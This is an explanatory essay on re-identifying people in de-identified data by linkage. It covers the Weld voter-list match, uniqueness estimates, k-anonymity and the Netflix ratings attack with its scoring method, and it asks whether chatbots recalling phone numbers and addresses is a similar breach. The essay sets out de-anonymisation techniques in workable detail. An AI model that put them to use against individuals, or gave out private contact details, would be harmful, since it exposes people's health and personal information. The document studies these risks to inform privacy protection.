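# Re-identification by linkage, and whether a language model's recall of personal data is a privacy breach

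## De-identified records, outside data and the question about language models

De-identified data are records about people with names and other direct identifiers removed. Hospitals, census offices and companies produce them so that researchers can study illness, income or buying habits without learning who the individuals are. Much American medical research depends on de-identification under the HIPAA Privacy Rule, the main US regulation on health records. In the mid-1990s researchers began to re-identify people in "anonymous" records by matching the records with other information about the same people. Until then, those who handled such data had assumed for decades that deleting the names was enough. Garfinkel, Near and colleagues (2023), in *De-Identifying Government Datasets*, a guide written for the US standards agency NIST, note that the early attackers seemed mostly to want academic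 credit and to embarrass the data's publisher. More recently, journalists, activists and criminals have used the same techniques on commercial location data.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, have prompted a complaint that sounds similar. A model can output a real person's phone number because the number was in the text it was trained on. Whether this is the same kind of breach as re-identification by linkage depends on how each one works.

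### A hospital table with the names removed

Suppose a hospital keeps these five records, all invented:

| Name | Birth date | Sex | ZIP code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | 14 March 1961 | F | 60614 | Asthma |
| Carl Benson | 2 July 1958 | M | 60614 | Diabetes |
| Dev Mehta | 30 November 1957 | M | 60614 | Diabetes |
| Joan Fisk | 9 May 1983 | F | 60622 | Depression |
| Paul Osei | 21 January 1990 | M | 60622 | Broken wrist |

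The name is a direct identifier, a value that by itself names one person or provides a way to contact them. Phone numbers and email addresses are also direct identifiers. Garfinkel and colleagues use a definition that adds "within a specific operational context", which matters because there may be forty Joan Fisks in the country and only one among this hospital's patients.

The hospital deletes the first column before giving the file to outsiders. Someone who reads only the fourth row can no longer tell that it is Fisk's. But the row still contains the birth date, sex and ZIP code (the American postal code). Together these form a quasi-identifier, a set of attributes that can single out one person although none of them does so alone.

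Rough arithmetic shows why ZIP code, birth date and sex can together identify a person. In a ZIP code with 30,000 residents, eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give about 58,000 possible combinations, nearly twice the number of residents. If births were spread evenly across those years, about 60 per cent of residents would share their combination with nobody else in the ZIP code. More generally, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) state in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* that 33 bits of information are enough to pick one person out of the whole world. Each bit is a yes-or-no answer that halves the number of candidates, and 33 of them can distinguish about 8.6 billion people (2³³).

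An outsider then finds a running club's roster online that lists Joan Fisk, female, born 9 May 1983, ZIP code 60622. The roster is auxiliary data, which is anything an outsider knows or can obtain about a person that is not in the released file. Auxiliary data can also be personal knowledge. *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance in the Survey of Income and Program Participation* (2024), a National Academies expert panel's report on a US household survey, mentions what a coworker or an ex-spouse happens to know.

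The outsider compares the roster with the hospital file on the three columns they share, and exactly one row matches on all three. Linkage is matching a released record with auxiliary data about the same person, and re-identification is attaching the right person to the record. The outsider now also has Fisk's diagnosis, which was not in the roster.

The match could still be wrong. Perhaps Fisk was never a patient at this hospital, and the row belongs to another woman in the same ZIP code who was born on the same day. The match is reliable only if the combination is unique in the surrounding population as well as in the file. NIST's glossary distinguishes correct re-identifications from "putative" ones, which may or may not be correct. A match that a researcher announces without checking is only putative.

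Quasi-identifiers do not have to be demographic. Garfinkel and colleagues describe a file of medical test results that lists the room and time of each patient's visit. Even with the names removed, someone could identify the patients by joining the file to a second list of rooms, times and names. The hospital cannot know whether such a list exists, so Garfinkel and colleagues advise against using the word "anonymization" at all. Narayanan and Shmatikov add that the usual remedy of making a few columns less precise, such as replacing birth dates with birth years, fails when a dataset holds hundreds or thousands of observations about each person, as records of films watched or places visited do.

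### Which record, which fact, and whether you are there at all

A disclosure is a release from which a recipient learns something about a particular person. (People disagree about whether it is enough that a recipient could learn something.) Recipients can learn different kinds of things, and the differences are easy to miss when they learn them all at once, as in Fisk's case.

Identity disclosure occurs when a recipient learns which record belongs to a person, and attribute disclosure occurs when the recipient learns a fact about that person. Either can happen without the other. Suppose a neighbour knows that Carl Benson has been a patient, that he is in his sixties and that he lives in ZIP code 60614. If two records match and both list diabetes, the neighbour learns Benson's diagnosis without knowing which record is his. Conversely, someone who already knew every value in Benson's record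 could identify it as his without learning anything else about him.

Membership disclosure reveals only that a person is in the data. That matters little if the data come from a general hospital, but if they come from a psychiatric clinic, it may reveal everything the person wanted to keep secret. It can happen even when no individual rows are released. According to the National Academies, Homer and colleagues showed in 2008 that published genetic summary statistics could reveal whether a given person had been in the group studied, and the US National Institutes of Health then restricted access to such summaries. Researchers have since built similar attacks on machine-learning models to test whether a person's data were in the training set.

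The older statistical literature also describes inferential disclosure, in which a release lets someone estimate a fact about you more accurately than before. Taken literally, nearly all research would count as disclosure under this definition. If a study finds that smoking and lung cancer go together, everyone can revise their estimate of the cancer risk of smokers they know, including smokers who weren't in the study. Garfinkel and colleagues offer a narrower rule, under which a breach of confidentiality occurs when an inference about a person improves because that person's own data went into the output. Differential privacy quantifies this by setting a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. For a chatbot, the equivalent question is whether it would have produced a phone number if the page containing that number had never been in the training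 text.

### How a language model can output a phone number

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token, meaning a word or a piece of one, that might come next. Developers train it on enormous quantities of writing. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses datasets of trillions of tokens, some of which may include personal information, according to its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. In each of a vast number of training steps, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its computation, to make the correct token slightly more probable. The finished model is a file containing billions of weights. The file has no row for Joan Fisk or column for telephone numbers, and the same weights take part in predicting text of every sort, so nobody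 can look a person up by opening it. On these grounds OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on".

The same adjustments can still lead a model to reproduce a particular string. If the words "call Marta on" precede the same nine digits on many web pages, training keeps raising the probability of each digit given the ones before it. To write text, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and predicts again. Suppose it produces the number digit by digit and gives each correct digit a 90 per cent chance. It will then produce the whole number about 39 times in a hundred (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39), compared with once in a billion tries for random guessing. The number is in the weights in the sense that the weights compute it, even if nobody can locate it there. This retention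 of specific training text is called memorisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models memorise more and that text repeated often in training is much more likely to be memorised.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) measured the effect on real contact details in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*. They took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numeric addresses of computers on the internet) from the training text of Pythia, a family of small research models, and gave each model the words that came just before each detail. The largest model they tested completed 13.6 per cent of the details exactly (about 66), and the smallest completed 2.7 per cent. These are not rates for commercial chatbots, which are far larger and are also trained to refuse requests for private information. But they do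 show that OpenAI's sentence about copies, though a fair description of the file, is little comfort to Marta. OpenAI concedes in another explainer that its models "may occasionally repeat widely quoted content".

A string that looks like personal data, however, is very weak evidence of recall. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) illustrates this with the prompt "please send an email to", after which a model nearly always writes something in the form of an address, real or not. The researchers therefore checked the output against the training text. They prompted an open model called GPT-J-6B 5,000 times with an empty email header, and on average its replies contained 374 different addresses that occur in the emails of the energy company Enron, which were part of its training text. Even a match is not quite proof, because a model that has learned the pattern of a company's addresses can guess others.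 Recall means outputting a true personal detail because that detail was in the training data, which excludes lucky guesses and details copied from the user's own prompt.

### The old breach and the new complaint

In the older cases, a publisher released data that it called anonymous, and someone else re-identified people in it. Latanya Sweeney found a Massachusetts governor's hospital record using a voter list. Narayanan and Shmatikov traced film ratings released by Netflix back to individual subscribers. Neither release included names, so the attackers had to get them from another source.

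The developer of a language model either releases the weights for anyone to download or keeps them and offers a chat service. A user who types a request may get back a personal detail, often with a name already attached. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) recounts a test by the technology site Futurism, whose reporters used prompts as simple as a name followed by the word "address". The chatbot Grok reportedly gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who were not public figures. The reporters did not need a second dataset to work out whose addresses these were. But a chatbot with web access can also fetch an address from a live page, so a correct answer alone is not enough to tell whether the address came from the page or from the weights.

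Language models sometimes give out a private person's phone number as the number of a business. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono…* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls and messages from strangers looking for businesses between August and October 2026. One wanted a refund from an online pharmacy, and another wanted a used mountain bike. Where he could trace the source, it was mostly Google's Gemini Flash, and in one case ChatGPT, which had given his number as a restaurant's. The mistake also exposed a woman who sent him her name, her photograph and details of a treatment she wanted for menopause symptoms. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) mentions a software developer in Israel who began getting customer-service calls in much the same way.

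Nobody has established that Fernando's case is one of recall. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) summarises the competing explanations. The AI safety researcher Linda Petrini thinks the number may have appeared on commercial web pages that ended up in the training data. Fernando has had the line only since 2021 and suspects that a company used it before him. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, suggests that the models may have made the number up, since they do not produce digits evenly and often repeat some combinations. Google also said that the number may have been invented, and an ordinary web search for it found nothing. Two companies' systems produced the same number, which slightly favours Petrini's explanation but is weak evidence. If Hernández-Orallo is right, the calls were a real intrusion on Fernando even though no data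 about him had leaked.

Anyone relying on the comparison first needs to establish what the older attacks proved and which test of disclosure they support. One correct match shows that one record was open to attack, but not how many others were or how much work it would have taken to match them. A release might count as a disclosure as soon as re-identification is possible, only when it is likely by means that somebody would really use, or only once somebody has done it. Narayanan and Shmatikov want to put the burden of proof on whoever holds the data, who would have to show that nobody can link the records to individuals.

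It is unclear whether that test fits a language model. It was devised for a file released without names, which an outsider matches to names from another source to learn something confidential. A model may give the name and the number together, and the number may already have been on a public web page. Garfinkel and colleagues warn that an agency can rarely recall a file once it has published it. The same is true of model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but a company that runs a chat service can change the service's output overnight.

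## Joining a hospital file to a voter list

The Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission buys health insurance for state employees. In the mid-1990s it had records on about 135,000 employees and family members, with nearly a hundred items per medical visit. The commission believed the records were anonymous because they contained no names, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Each record still included the patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex.

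Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science at MIT, looked in the file for the state's governor, William Weld, who lived in Cambridge. The Cambridge voter registration list cost twenty dollars and came on two diskettes (Sweeney, 2002, *k-anonymity*). It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. The commission's file also contained ZIP code, birth date and sex, so anyone with both files could use those fields to match records.

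Weld was born on 31 July 1945 and lived in ZIP code 02138, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Six people on the voter list had that birth date. Three were men, and only one of them lived in 02138. A medical record for a man with that birth date and ZIP code therefore looked like the governor's, and it listed his diagnoses, procedures and medications.

Many other voters were as exposed as Weld. Sweeney (1997), in *Weaving Technology and Policy Together to Maintain Confidentiality*, counted how many people on the Cambridge list could be singled out by their birth date, alone or with one other detail. Birth date alone was unique for 12 per cent of the voters, birth date and sex for 29 per cent, birth date and five-digit ZIP code for 69 per cent, and birth date and full postal code for 97 per cent.

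### How many Americans are unique

Those percentages describe a list of voters. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is in the hospital file needs a combination that is unique in the whole population, including people who aren't on the voter list.

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that 87 per cent of people in the United States (216 million of 248 million) were probably unique by birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. The figure became famous, but Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, estimated 61 per cent for 1990 and 63 per cent for 2000, so the years between the two censuses do not explain the gap. Golle did not have enough detail about Sweeney's method to explain the gap definitely, but suspected that the coarse age data available by ZIP code in 1990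 played a part.

Much of the gap seems to come from how Sweeney counted. The working paper divides the residents of each ZIP code into age bands and counts the possible combinations of sex and birth date in each band. For ages 19 to 24 that is 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380. It treats everyone in that band as unique if the ZIP code has 4,380 or fewer people of that age, and no one as unique if it has more. But people in a band below the limit can still share a sex and birth date. In a band of 4,000, the rule counts all 4,000 as unique, while only about 1,600 would be if birthdays were scattered at random. In a band of 5,000 the rule counts none, and the right answer is again about 1,600. So 87 per cent is the share of Americans who live in bands small enough that everyone could be unique, and the share who actually are unique is a good deal smaller.

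Golle estimated that share directly. Take *n* people of the same sex, in the same ZIP code, born in the same year. One of them is alone on their birthday if each of the other *n* − 1 was born on one of the remaining 364 days, which has probability (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected number of people who are alone is therefore

*n* × (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹.

Among 100 people who share a ZIP code, sex and year of birth, about 76 have a birthday that no one else in the group shares. Among 300, only about 132 do. Adding up these counts for every combination of ZIP code, sex and year of birth gives the national figure.

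Americans are concentrated in large ZIP codes and large age groups, where they are more likely to share a birth date. A rough calculation in American Scientist (2014) ignores this and spreads them evenly over ages and ZIP codes. It also gives 87 per cent, apparently by coincidence, since Sweeney used the census's real age counts. Sweeney, Abu and Winn call the 87 per cent an upper bound in *Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name* (2013).

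Golle's figure of 63 per cent still means that most people in the country are unique, but he also shows that much of the risk comes from the exact birthday. If the file gives only the month and year of birth, the share of people who are unique falls to 4.2 per cent, and with the year alone it falls to 0.2 per cent. With the full birth date but the county instead of the ZIP code, it is 14.8 per cent. The risk is lowest around age 20, because students are concentrated in college towns, and it rises quickly after 50.

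### The residents who were not on the list

*The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) uses census data to check whether Weld, who was 50 at the time of the hospital visit, was the only man in ZIP code 02138 with his birth date. Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, estimates that Cambridge had about 99,435 residents at the time, so the voter list covered only 55 per cent of them. Retellings have tended to omit this. The law professor Paul Ohm, whom Barth-Jones quotes, described Cambridge as a city of 54,000 residents, which is roughly the number of voters on the list.

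An unregistered man could have shared Weld's birthday and ZIP code without anyone's noticing. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in 02138. If the number was the same at the time of the match, Weld was the only one born on his day if each of the other 173 was born on some other day:

(364/365)¹⁷³ ≈ 0.62.

Barth-Jones treats 150 men as a reasonable minimum, which makes the exponent 149 and the result about 66 per cent. By this estimate, the voter list gave at best a two-thirds chance of identifying the right man, though most people who hear the story assume the match was certain.

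The objection is sound, but the calculation overstates the chance that another man shared Weld's birthday. It counts all 173 men as possible matches, although the voter list had already ruled out those who were registered. By Barth-Jones's own estimate, about 35 per cent of voting-age residents were not on the list. If the same share applied to men aged 50, about 61 of the 173 were unlisted, and the chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)⁶¹, or about 85 per cent.

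A second man with Governor Weld's birth date and ZIP code would have caused confusion only if he was also in the commission's file, which covered roughly one Massachusetts resident in 45. Anyone who already knew that Weld was in the file didn't need the voter list, because if only one patient in the file matched his birth date, sex and ZIP code, that patient had to be him.

The missing residents matter much more when the target is a stranger, whom the attacker has no reason to expect in the file. If the list omits one person with the same combination, the match has at best an even chance of being right. Younger targets are even harder to identify. Weld's ZIP code, near Harvard, had about a thousand men aged 20, and only about 6 per cent of them would have had a unique birth date, even on a perfect list. For Cambridge as a whole, Barth-Jones estimates that about 45,000 adults were unique by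 the three values and that about 29,000 of these, or 29 per cent of the city, were on the voter list. They were at risk only if they were also in the commission's file.

### What the newspapers had printed

News reports offered another way to find Weld's record. On 18 May 1996 he collapsed on stage at Bentley College. Newspapers reported that he had an electrocardiogram, a chest X-ray, blood tests and a stress test at Deaconess Waltham hospital, was diagnosed with influenza, and went home the next day. The commission's file had visit dates, procedures and diagnoses, so anyone who had followed the story could look for a matching record and be fairly sure whose it was. Barth-Jones therefore calls the voter list "superfluous" for identifying Weld, and it would not have been enough by itself.

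That may be right about the list, but it is a weak argument that the hospital file was safe. A news report is also auxiliary data. A reader can match on a date, hospital and diagnosis instead of a birth date, sex and ZIP code, and find the same record, including details the newspapers had not printed. Linkage still works as a method, but the claim that the voter list alone made the match certain has to be dropped.

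Barth-Jones has a stronger argument that Weld was an unusually easy target, since few patients have their test results reported on the evening news. EFF, which is much more worried about re-identification, similarly concedes that studies of this kind show that people can be re-identified, not that everyone will be. Barth-Jones accepts that the commission put too many people at risk by releasing exact birth dates and ZIP codes, but argues that the HIPAA rules have since removed most of that risk.

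### Matches that someone checked

Before 2013, hardly anyone had checked whether such matches were correct. Two studies did so that year, one using voter lists and the other using newspapers.

The Personal Genome Project publishes volunteers' DNA and health details online. The profiles carry no names, but the consent form does not guarantee anonymity. Sweeney and colleagues copied all 1,130 public profiles in September 2011 and found that 579 gave a full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. They compared these with voter registrations from a data broker, which covered an estimated 72 per cent of voters, and 130 profiles matched exactly one voter. They also searched a public-records website, which gave 156 unique matches. Another 103 names, some belonging to people already matched, were in the file names of DNA data that volunteers had uploaded, so finding them required no linkage.

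The researchers put names to 241 profiles and sent them to the project's staff for checking. The staff found 84 per cent of the names correct, or up to 97 per cent if nicknames such as "Jim" for "James" count as matches. Of the 130 names that came from voter data, 121 (93 per cent) were correct. These voter data were also incomplete, so this is about as close as anyone has come to a direct test of Barth-Jones's worry. The share of wrong names was much lower than one in three.

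National uniqueness figures are a poor guide to how many records an attacker will match. If 63 per cent of people are unique and the voter data cover 72 per cent of them, one would expect to name about 45 per cent of the profiles, but the voter data yielded names for only 22 per cent. Sweeney and colleagues put the low yield down partly to gaps and errors in the data and partly to people moving house, as the profiles dated from as early as 2006.

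The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* calls the Weld and genome files "barely or very poorly de-identified data" and says no expert would consider a public file with those three values de-identified. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that these studies prove de-identification never works. It would have been less useful in the mid-1990s, when the commission thought its file was anonymous.

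For *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, Sweeney (2013) paid the state fifty dollars for a file of 648,384 hospital stays from 2011. The file had no names or full birth dates, but it gave five-digit ZIP codes and ages in months. The auxiliary data were 66 local news stories that mentioned someone going to hospital, mostly after car crashes and assaults. After leaving out people treated in other states, Sweeney had 81 patients to look for in the file.

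A public-records search supplied each person's birth date and ZIP code. Sweeney translated the accident in the news story into likely diagnosis codes and worked out a one-month window for the admission from the discharge month and the length of stay. A program then compared these details with every record in the hospital file and accepted a match only if exactly one record fitted. If none fitted, the program tried again without one or two of the values. One story reported that a 61-year-old motorcyclist had gone to Lincoln Hospital, but his record listed a different hospital and an age of 60.

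Thirty-five of the 81 people (43 per cent) matched a single record. Ten matched two records, eleven matched three or more, and 25 matched none. A temporary worker with no technical training then searched the web for five cases the program had missed or could match only loosely, and found all five in two days. About a third of the 35 matched records mentioned something sensitive that had little to do with the accident, such as a venereal disease or drug dependency.

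A news reporter chose 15 of the 35 to telephone and reached eight, all of whom had been matched correctly. That is encouraging but not strong evidence of perfect accuracy, because if one match in ten were wrong, all eight would still be correct about 43 per cent of the time. The match rate, also 43 per cent, applies only to people whose accidents had made the papers, and 35 records are a tiny part of a file of 648,384. Sweeney answers that employers, lenders and relatives often know the kind of detail a newspaper prints, such as when and where someone went to hospital and roughly why. The size of the file doesn't protect a member of staff whose employer is looking for their record.

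The later published version of Sweeney's *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* reports that Washington responded to the study by restricting the fields used for the matching and requiring an application for the more detailed data. Other states believed that Washington had been unusually exposed because it released ages in months. *Risks to Patient Privacy*, by Yoo, Thaler and colleagues, tested this by trying the same method on Maine and Vermont, which did not release ages in months. In Maine, 69 of 244 people in the news (28.3 per cent) each matched a single record, as did 16 of 47 (34 per cent) in Vermont. When the researchers cut the files down to the HIPAA standard, the rates dropped to 3.2 per cent in Maine and 10.6 per cent in Vermont.

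### Hiding each patient in a group

Sweeney proposed making sure that no record in a release is unique. A release is *k*-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least *k* records. The publisher chooses *k* and blurs or deletes values until the condition holds. Someone who joins the release to an outside list on those columns will then find at least *k* matching records, or none.

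The five invented patients from the hospital table can be made 2-anonymous like this:

| Birth date | Sex | ZIP code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1959 | M | 60614 | Diabetes |
| 1950–1959 | M | 60614 | Diabetes |
| 1960–1999 | Any | 606** | Asthma |
| 1960–1999 | Any | 606** | Depression |
| 1960–1999 | Any | 606** | Broken wrist |

Joan Fisk's entry in the running club's roster now fits the last three rows equally well, and they list three different diagnoses, so the attack that worked before fails. But both of the rows that fit Carl Benson list diabetes, so *k*-anonymity has prevented identity disclosure but not attribute disclosure. A larger *k* would not help if everyone in the group had diabetes. The example table in Sweeney's paper has the same flaw. Its eleven records include two black women born in 1965, both with hypertension, and two white men born in 1967, both with chest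 pain.

That paper does warn that a publisher creates a different weakness by releasing the same data twice. Suppose the hospital later publishes a second table giving only sex and diagnosis. It lists two women and three men, so it is also 2-anonymous. But "broken wrist" occurs once in each table, so a reader can join the two and learn that this patient was a man born between 1960 and 1999, a description that fits only Paul Osei.

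Later researchers tried to fix these faults. The web page *Research Accomplishments of Latanya Sweeney, Ph.D* lists several successors to *k*-anonymity, including *l*-diversity, which requires a variety of diagnoses within each group and so would rule out the pair with diabetes. Every fix removes some detail. In the table above, a researcher can no longer tell whether the patient with depression was male or female, or closer to 15 or 35 years old. Barth-Jones complains that *k*-anonymity can distort the relationships between variables that medical studies depend on, often without researchers noticing.

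The method also assumes, as Sweeney states openly, that the publisher can tell which columns an outsider might match. That is fairly easy for a voter list. But the program in the Washington study matched on hospital, month of admission and diagnosis, and the table above leaves the diagnosis column untouched. If the records show which films people have rated, any of those films may be one that an acquaintance already knows about.

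## Matching film ratings: the Netflix Prize attack

In October 2006 Netflix, then an online DVD rental service, offered a million dollars for a better way of recommending films. For the contest, it published 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 subscribers had made between December 1999 and December 2005, an average of 209 each. Each rating included the film, the date and a score of one to five stars. Netflix had replaced the subscribers' names with random numbers.

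Netflix said on the contest website that the file contained no customer information that should stay private. It wrote that even people who knew all their own ratings "probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data", because the file was a small sample (less than a tenth of the full data) and Netflix had altered some of it.

AOL had made a cruder mistake two months earlier, when it published about twenty million web searches by more than 650,000 users, again with numbers in place of names. The searches themselves contained names and places. User 4417749 had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people with the surname Arnold. *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006) quotes a New York Times passage describing how these searches led reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that they were hers. AOL took the file down within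 days, but other people had already copied it.

The Netflix file contained only films, dates and stars, so nobody could read a name or a town in it.

### Why a few films can identify someone

*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) treats the ratings as a table with a row for each subscriber and a column for each film. Almost every cell is empty, because even a keen viewer has rated only a small fraction of the films. Data like this are called sparse, and most rows in them look nothing like each other.

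If 5,000 of the 480,189 subscribers have rated a film, or about one in a hundred, an attacker who knows that someone rated it has 5,000 candidates. If people chose films independently, a second film of the same popularity would leave about 52 candidates and a third would leave fewer than one. People who like one Japanese horror film tend to like others, so the real numbers fall more slowly. The attacker can also use the star ratings and rating dates to narrow the candidates further.

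*k*-anonymity is hard to apply here because the quasi-identifier differs from person to person. If a colleague mentions three films over lunch, those films work as a quasi-identifier only for that colleague. Looking back in 2019, Narayanan and Shmatikov traced the basic insight to 1959 work on record linkage. In their view, companies now recorded so much about people that an attacker no longer needed birth dates and ZIP codes.

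The researchers measured how alike two records are by counting the films on which they agree and dividing by the number of films that appear in either. If one subscriber has rated 40 films and another 50, and they have 30 films in common and agree on all of them, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. For the vast majority of Netflix subscribers, no other record in the file scored above 0.5, even when the researchers compared only the lists of films, without star ratings or dates.

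The same measure gives them a definition of a privacy breach. Call the target's true record *r*. The attacker knows a few facts from it, some perhaps wrong, and uses them to produce a record *r′* from the file. The file is open to attack if some method achieves

Pr[Sim(*r*, *r′*) ≥ θ] ≥ ω,

where θ is how similar the two records must be and ω is how often the method must succeed. So an attacker who starts with a few facts about someone and ends up with most of the rest has breached that person's privacy.

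Under this definition, if two subscribers had nearly identical histories, finding either one's row would count as success, as with the two hospital records that fitted Carl Benson. The definition doesn't mention names, because the attacker already knows who the target is. For cases where the attacker is left with several candidates, Narayanan and Shmatikov give a second version, which measures how many more bits of information the attacker would need to choose among them.

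### Scoring every subscriber

The attack compares what the attacker knows with every record in the file and gives each record a score, summed over the films the attacker knows about. A film adds more to the score if the star ratings and dates agree closely. Each film is also weighted by 1/log(number of raters), so an obscure film counts for more than a blockbuster.

The formula in the paper cannot be quite what the researchers ran. For each film it multiplies the weight by

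e^((ρ − ρ′)/1.5) + e^((d − d′)/30),

where ρ and d are the stars and date the attacker knows, and ρ′ and d′ are those in the candidate record. With no minus sign in front and no absolute values, this rewards some kinds of disagreement. If the attacker knows that the target gave a film five stars, a candidate who also gave it five gets e⁰ = 1 for the stars, while a candidate who gave it one star gets e^(4/1.5), or about 14. A candidate who rated the film 300 days too early gets about 22,000 for the date. The preprint and the published conference paper print the same formula. It is almost certainly a slip, since the text describes a score that favours close agreement. The sensible reading is

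e^(−|ρ − ρ′|/1.5) + e^(−|d − d′|/30),

which is largest when both values match exactly and shrinks as they move apart in either direction. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, use exponentials of this form, with the minus signs and absolute values, in their own adaptation of the attack.

Suppose a colleague has mentioned three films to the attacker, who remembers roughly when the colleague saw them and what she thought of them. The table shows scores for two invented subscribers, calculated with the corrected formula and natural logarithms.

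| Film | Raters | Weight | Subscriber A | A's score | Subscriber B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 150,000 | 0.084 | Same stars, 3 days off | 0.160 | Same stars, same day | 0.168 |
| Minor hit | 5,000 | 0.117 | One star off, 6 days off | 0.156 | Same stars, 14 days off | 0.191 |
| Obscure documentary | 60 | 0.244 | Same stars, 3 days off | 0.465 | Not rated | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.781 | | 0.359 |

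A has the highest score, but some record always will, even if the colleague isn't in the file. The attack therefore divides the gap between the two highest scores by the standard deviation of all the scores, a measure of how spread out they are. The researchers call this ratio the eccentricity, and the attack accepts the top record only if the ratio is at least 1.5. If B is the runner-up and the standard deviation is 0.04, the eccentricity is 0.422/0.04, or about 10.6, so the attack accepts A.

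Without the documentary, B would lead by 0.359 to 0.316. The eccentricity would be only about 1.1, so the attack would report no match, which is the right decision if A is the colleague. The test can also reject the correct record when another happens to score nearly as well. Raising the threshold causes more of these misses and fewer false matches.

### How few ratings were enough

Narayanan and Shmatikov tested how much an attacker would need to know. They picked records from the Netflix file, copied a few ratings from each, added errors to the copies, and checked whether the attack could find the original record.

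An attacker who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings, of which two could be completely wrong, and their dates to within 14 days could single out 99 per cent of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68 per cent. For the other 32 per cent, the attacker needed about three more bits of information, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely candidates. Picking one subscriber from the whole file takes about 19 bits.

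Knowing the dates of ratings helped a great deal, and an attacker without them needed to know about more films. With star ratings but no dates for eight films outside the 500 most rated, six of them correct, the attack could single out 84 per cent of subscribers. Ninety per cent of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the top 500, and 80 per cent had rated at least ten.

These results are much better than the mathematics guarantees. Narayanan and Shmatikov prove that a simpler version of the attack works on any file of *N* records if the attacker knows at least

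*m* = (log *N* − log ε) / (−log(1 − δ))

randomly chosen facts about the target. Here ε is the accepted chance of failure and δ sets how different a record must be from the target's before it counts as a false match. Take ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.5. A false match then has less than a 0.5 chance of agreeing with the target on any one fact, and less than a 0.5*ᵐ* chance of agreeing on all *m*. With 480,189 records, the chance that at least one false match survives is at most 480,189 × 0.5*ᵐ*. That is 0.057 for 23 facts and 0.029 for 24, so the attacker needs 24.

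Eight ratings were plenty in the experiments. The theoretical bound is higher because it has to hold for any file, including one full of people with similar tastes, and tastes in the Netflix file varied much more. By the same arithmetic, eight correct facts would be enough if no false match had more than about a 13 per cent chance of agreeing on each one. This comparison slightly understates the practical attack, which could tolerate two wrong ratings in eight, while the simpler version rejects any record that disagrees on a single fact.

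Netflix had relied on two protections: altering the data and releasing only a sample of it. To check the alterations, the researchers asked some acquaintances for their full rating histories and found two of them in the file. Only 1 of 306 ratings differed for one person and 5 of 229 for the other, and those people may have changed their minds later. With so many ratings in agreement, these are the most certain identifications in the paper, but they revealed almost nothing new because the acquaintances had already handed over their histories.

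Sampling is a more serious obstacle, because the attack might pick out a stranger when the target isn't in the file. The researchers tested this by deleting the target's record and running the attack again. Given enough ratings, it usually found no match, which was correct. This resolves much of Barth-Jones's concern about people missing from the Cambridge voter list, assuming the subscribers Netflix left out were about as different from one another as those whose records it released.

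Netflix had no obvious way to change the file to prevent the attack and still run the contest. Making the star ratings less precise would have given little protection, since for most subscribers the list of films reveals about as much as the ratings do. The researchers thought that leaving out the film titles, as someone had suggested to them, would make the attack harder but not impossible. They also conjectured that adding enough random error to defeat the attack would make the data useless for recommending films.

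### Two matches that nobody could confirm

In the simulations, the attacker's knowledge came from the Netflix file itself. A real attacker needs another source, and Narayanan and Shmatikov tried the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people post film ratings publicly, often under their own names. They used ratings from only about fifty users because IMDb's terms restricted automated copying.

Two of the users matched records in the Netflix file, with eccentricities of about 28 and 15. One match rested mainly on the ratings and the other on the dates. The eccentricity was 2 or less for nearly all the other users. Some of those may have passed the 1.5 threshold from the simulations, but the researchers claimed only the two strong matches. These are very unlikely to be flukes, but the researchers had no way to confirm them. They therefore remain putative, in the sense of the NIST glossary,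 unlike the link between Thelma Arnold and her searches, which was confirmed.

KDnuggets (2007), a data-mining newsletter, objected that two matches were a long way from exposing every Netflix customer and that the method might work only for an extreme few. The researchers agreed that the test did not show what share of IMDb users they could find. But two matches in fifty does not mean a 4 per cent success rate, because the file covered only about one in eight Netflix subscribers, according to the preprint. Even if all fifty IMDb users had been subscribers, only about six would be expected to be in it.

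Wired's *Why "Anonymous" Data Sometimes Isn't* (2007) also stressed that the attack removed anonymity only for people in the file who had also rated films on IMDb. That is true of the IMDb test, but the simulations are more worrying because an attacker could learn eight ratings from a conversation. The researchers' example is a boss who chats with an employee about films and then looks up everything else the employee has watched.

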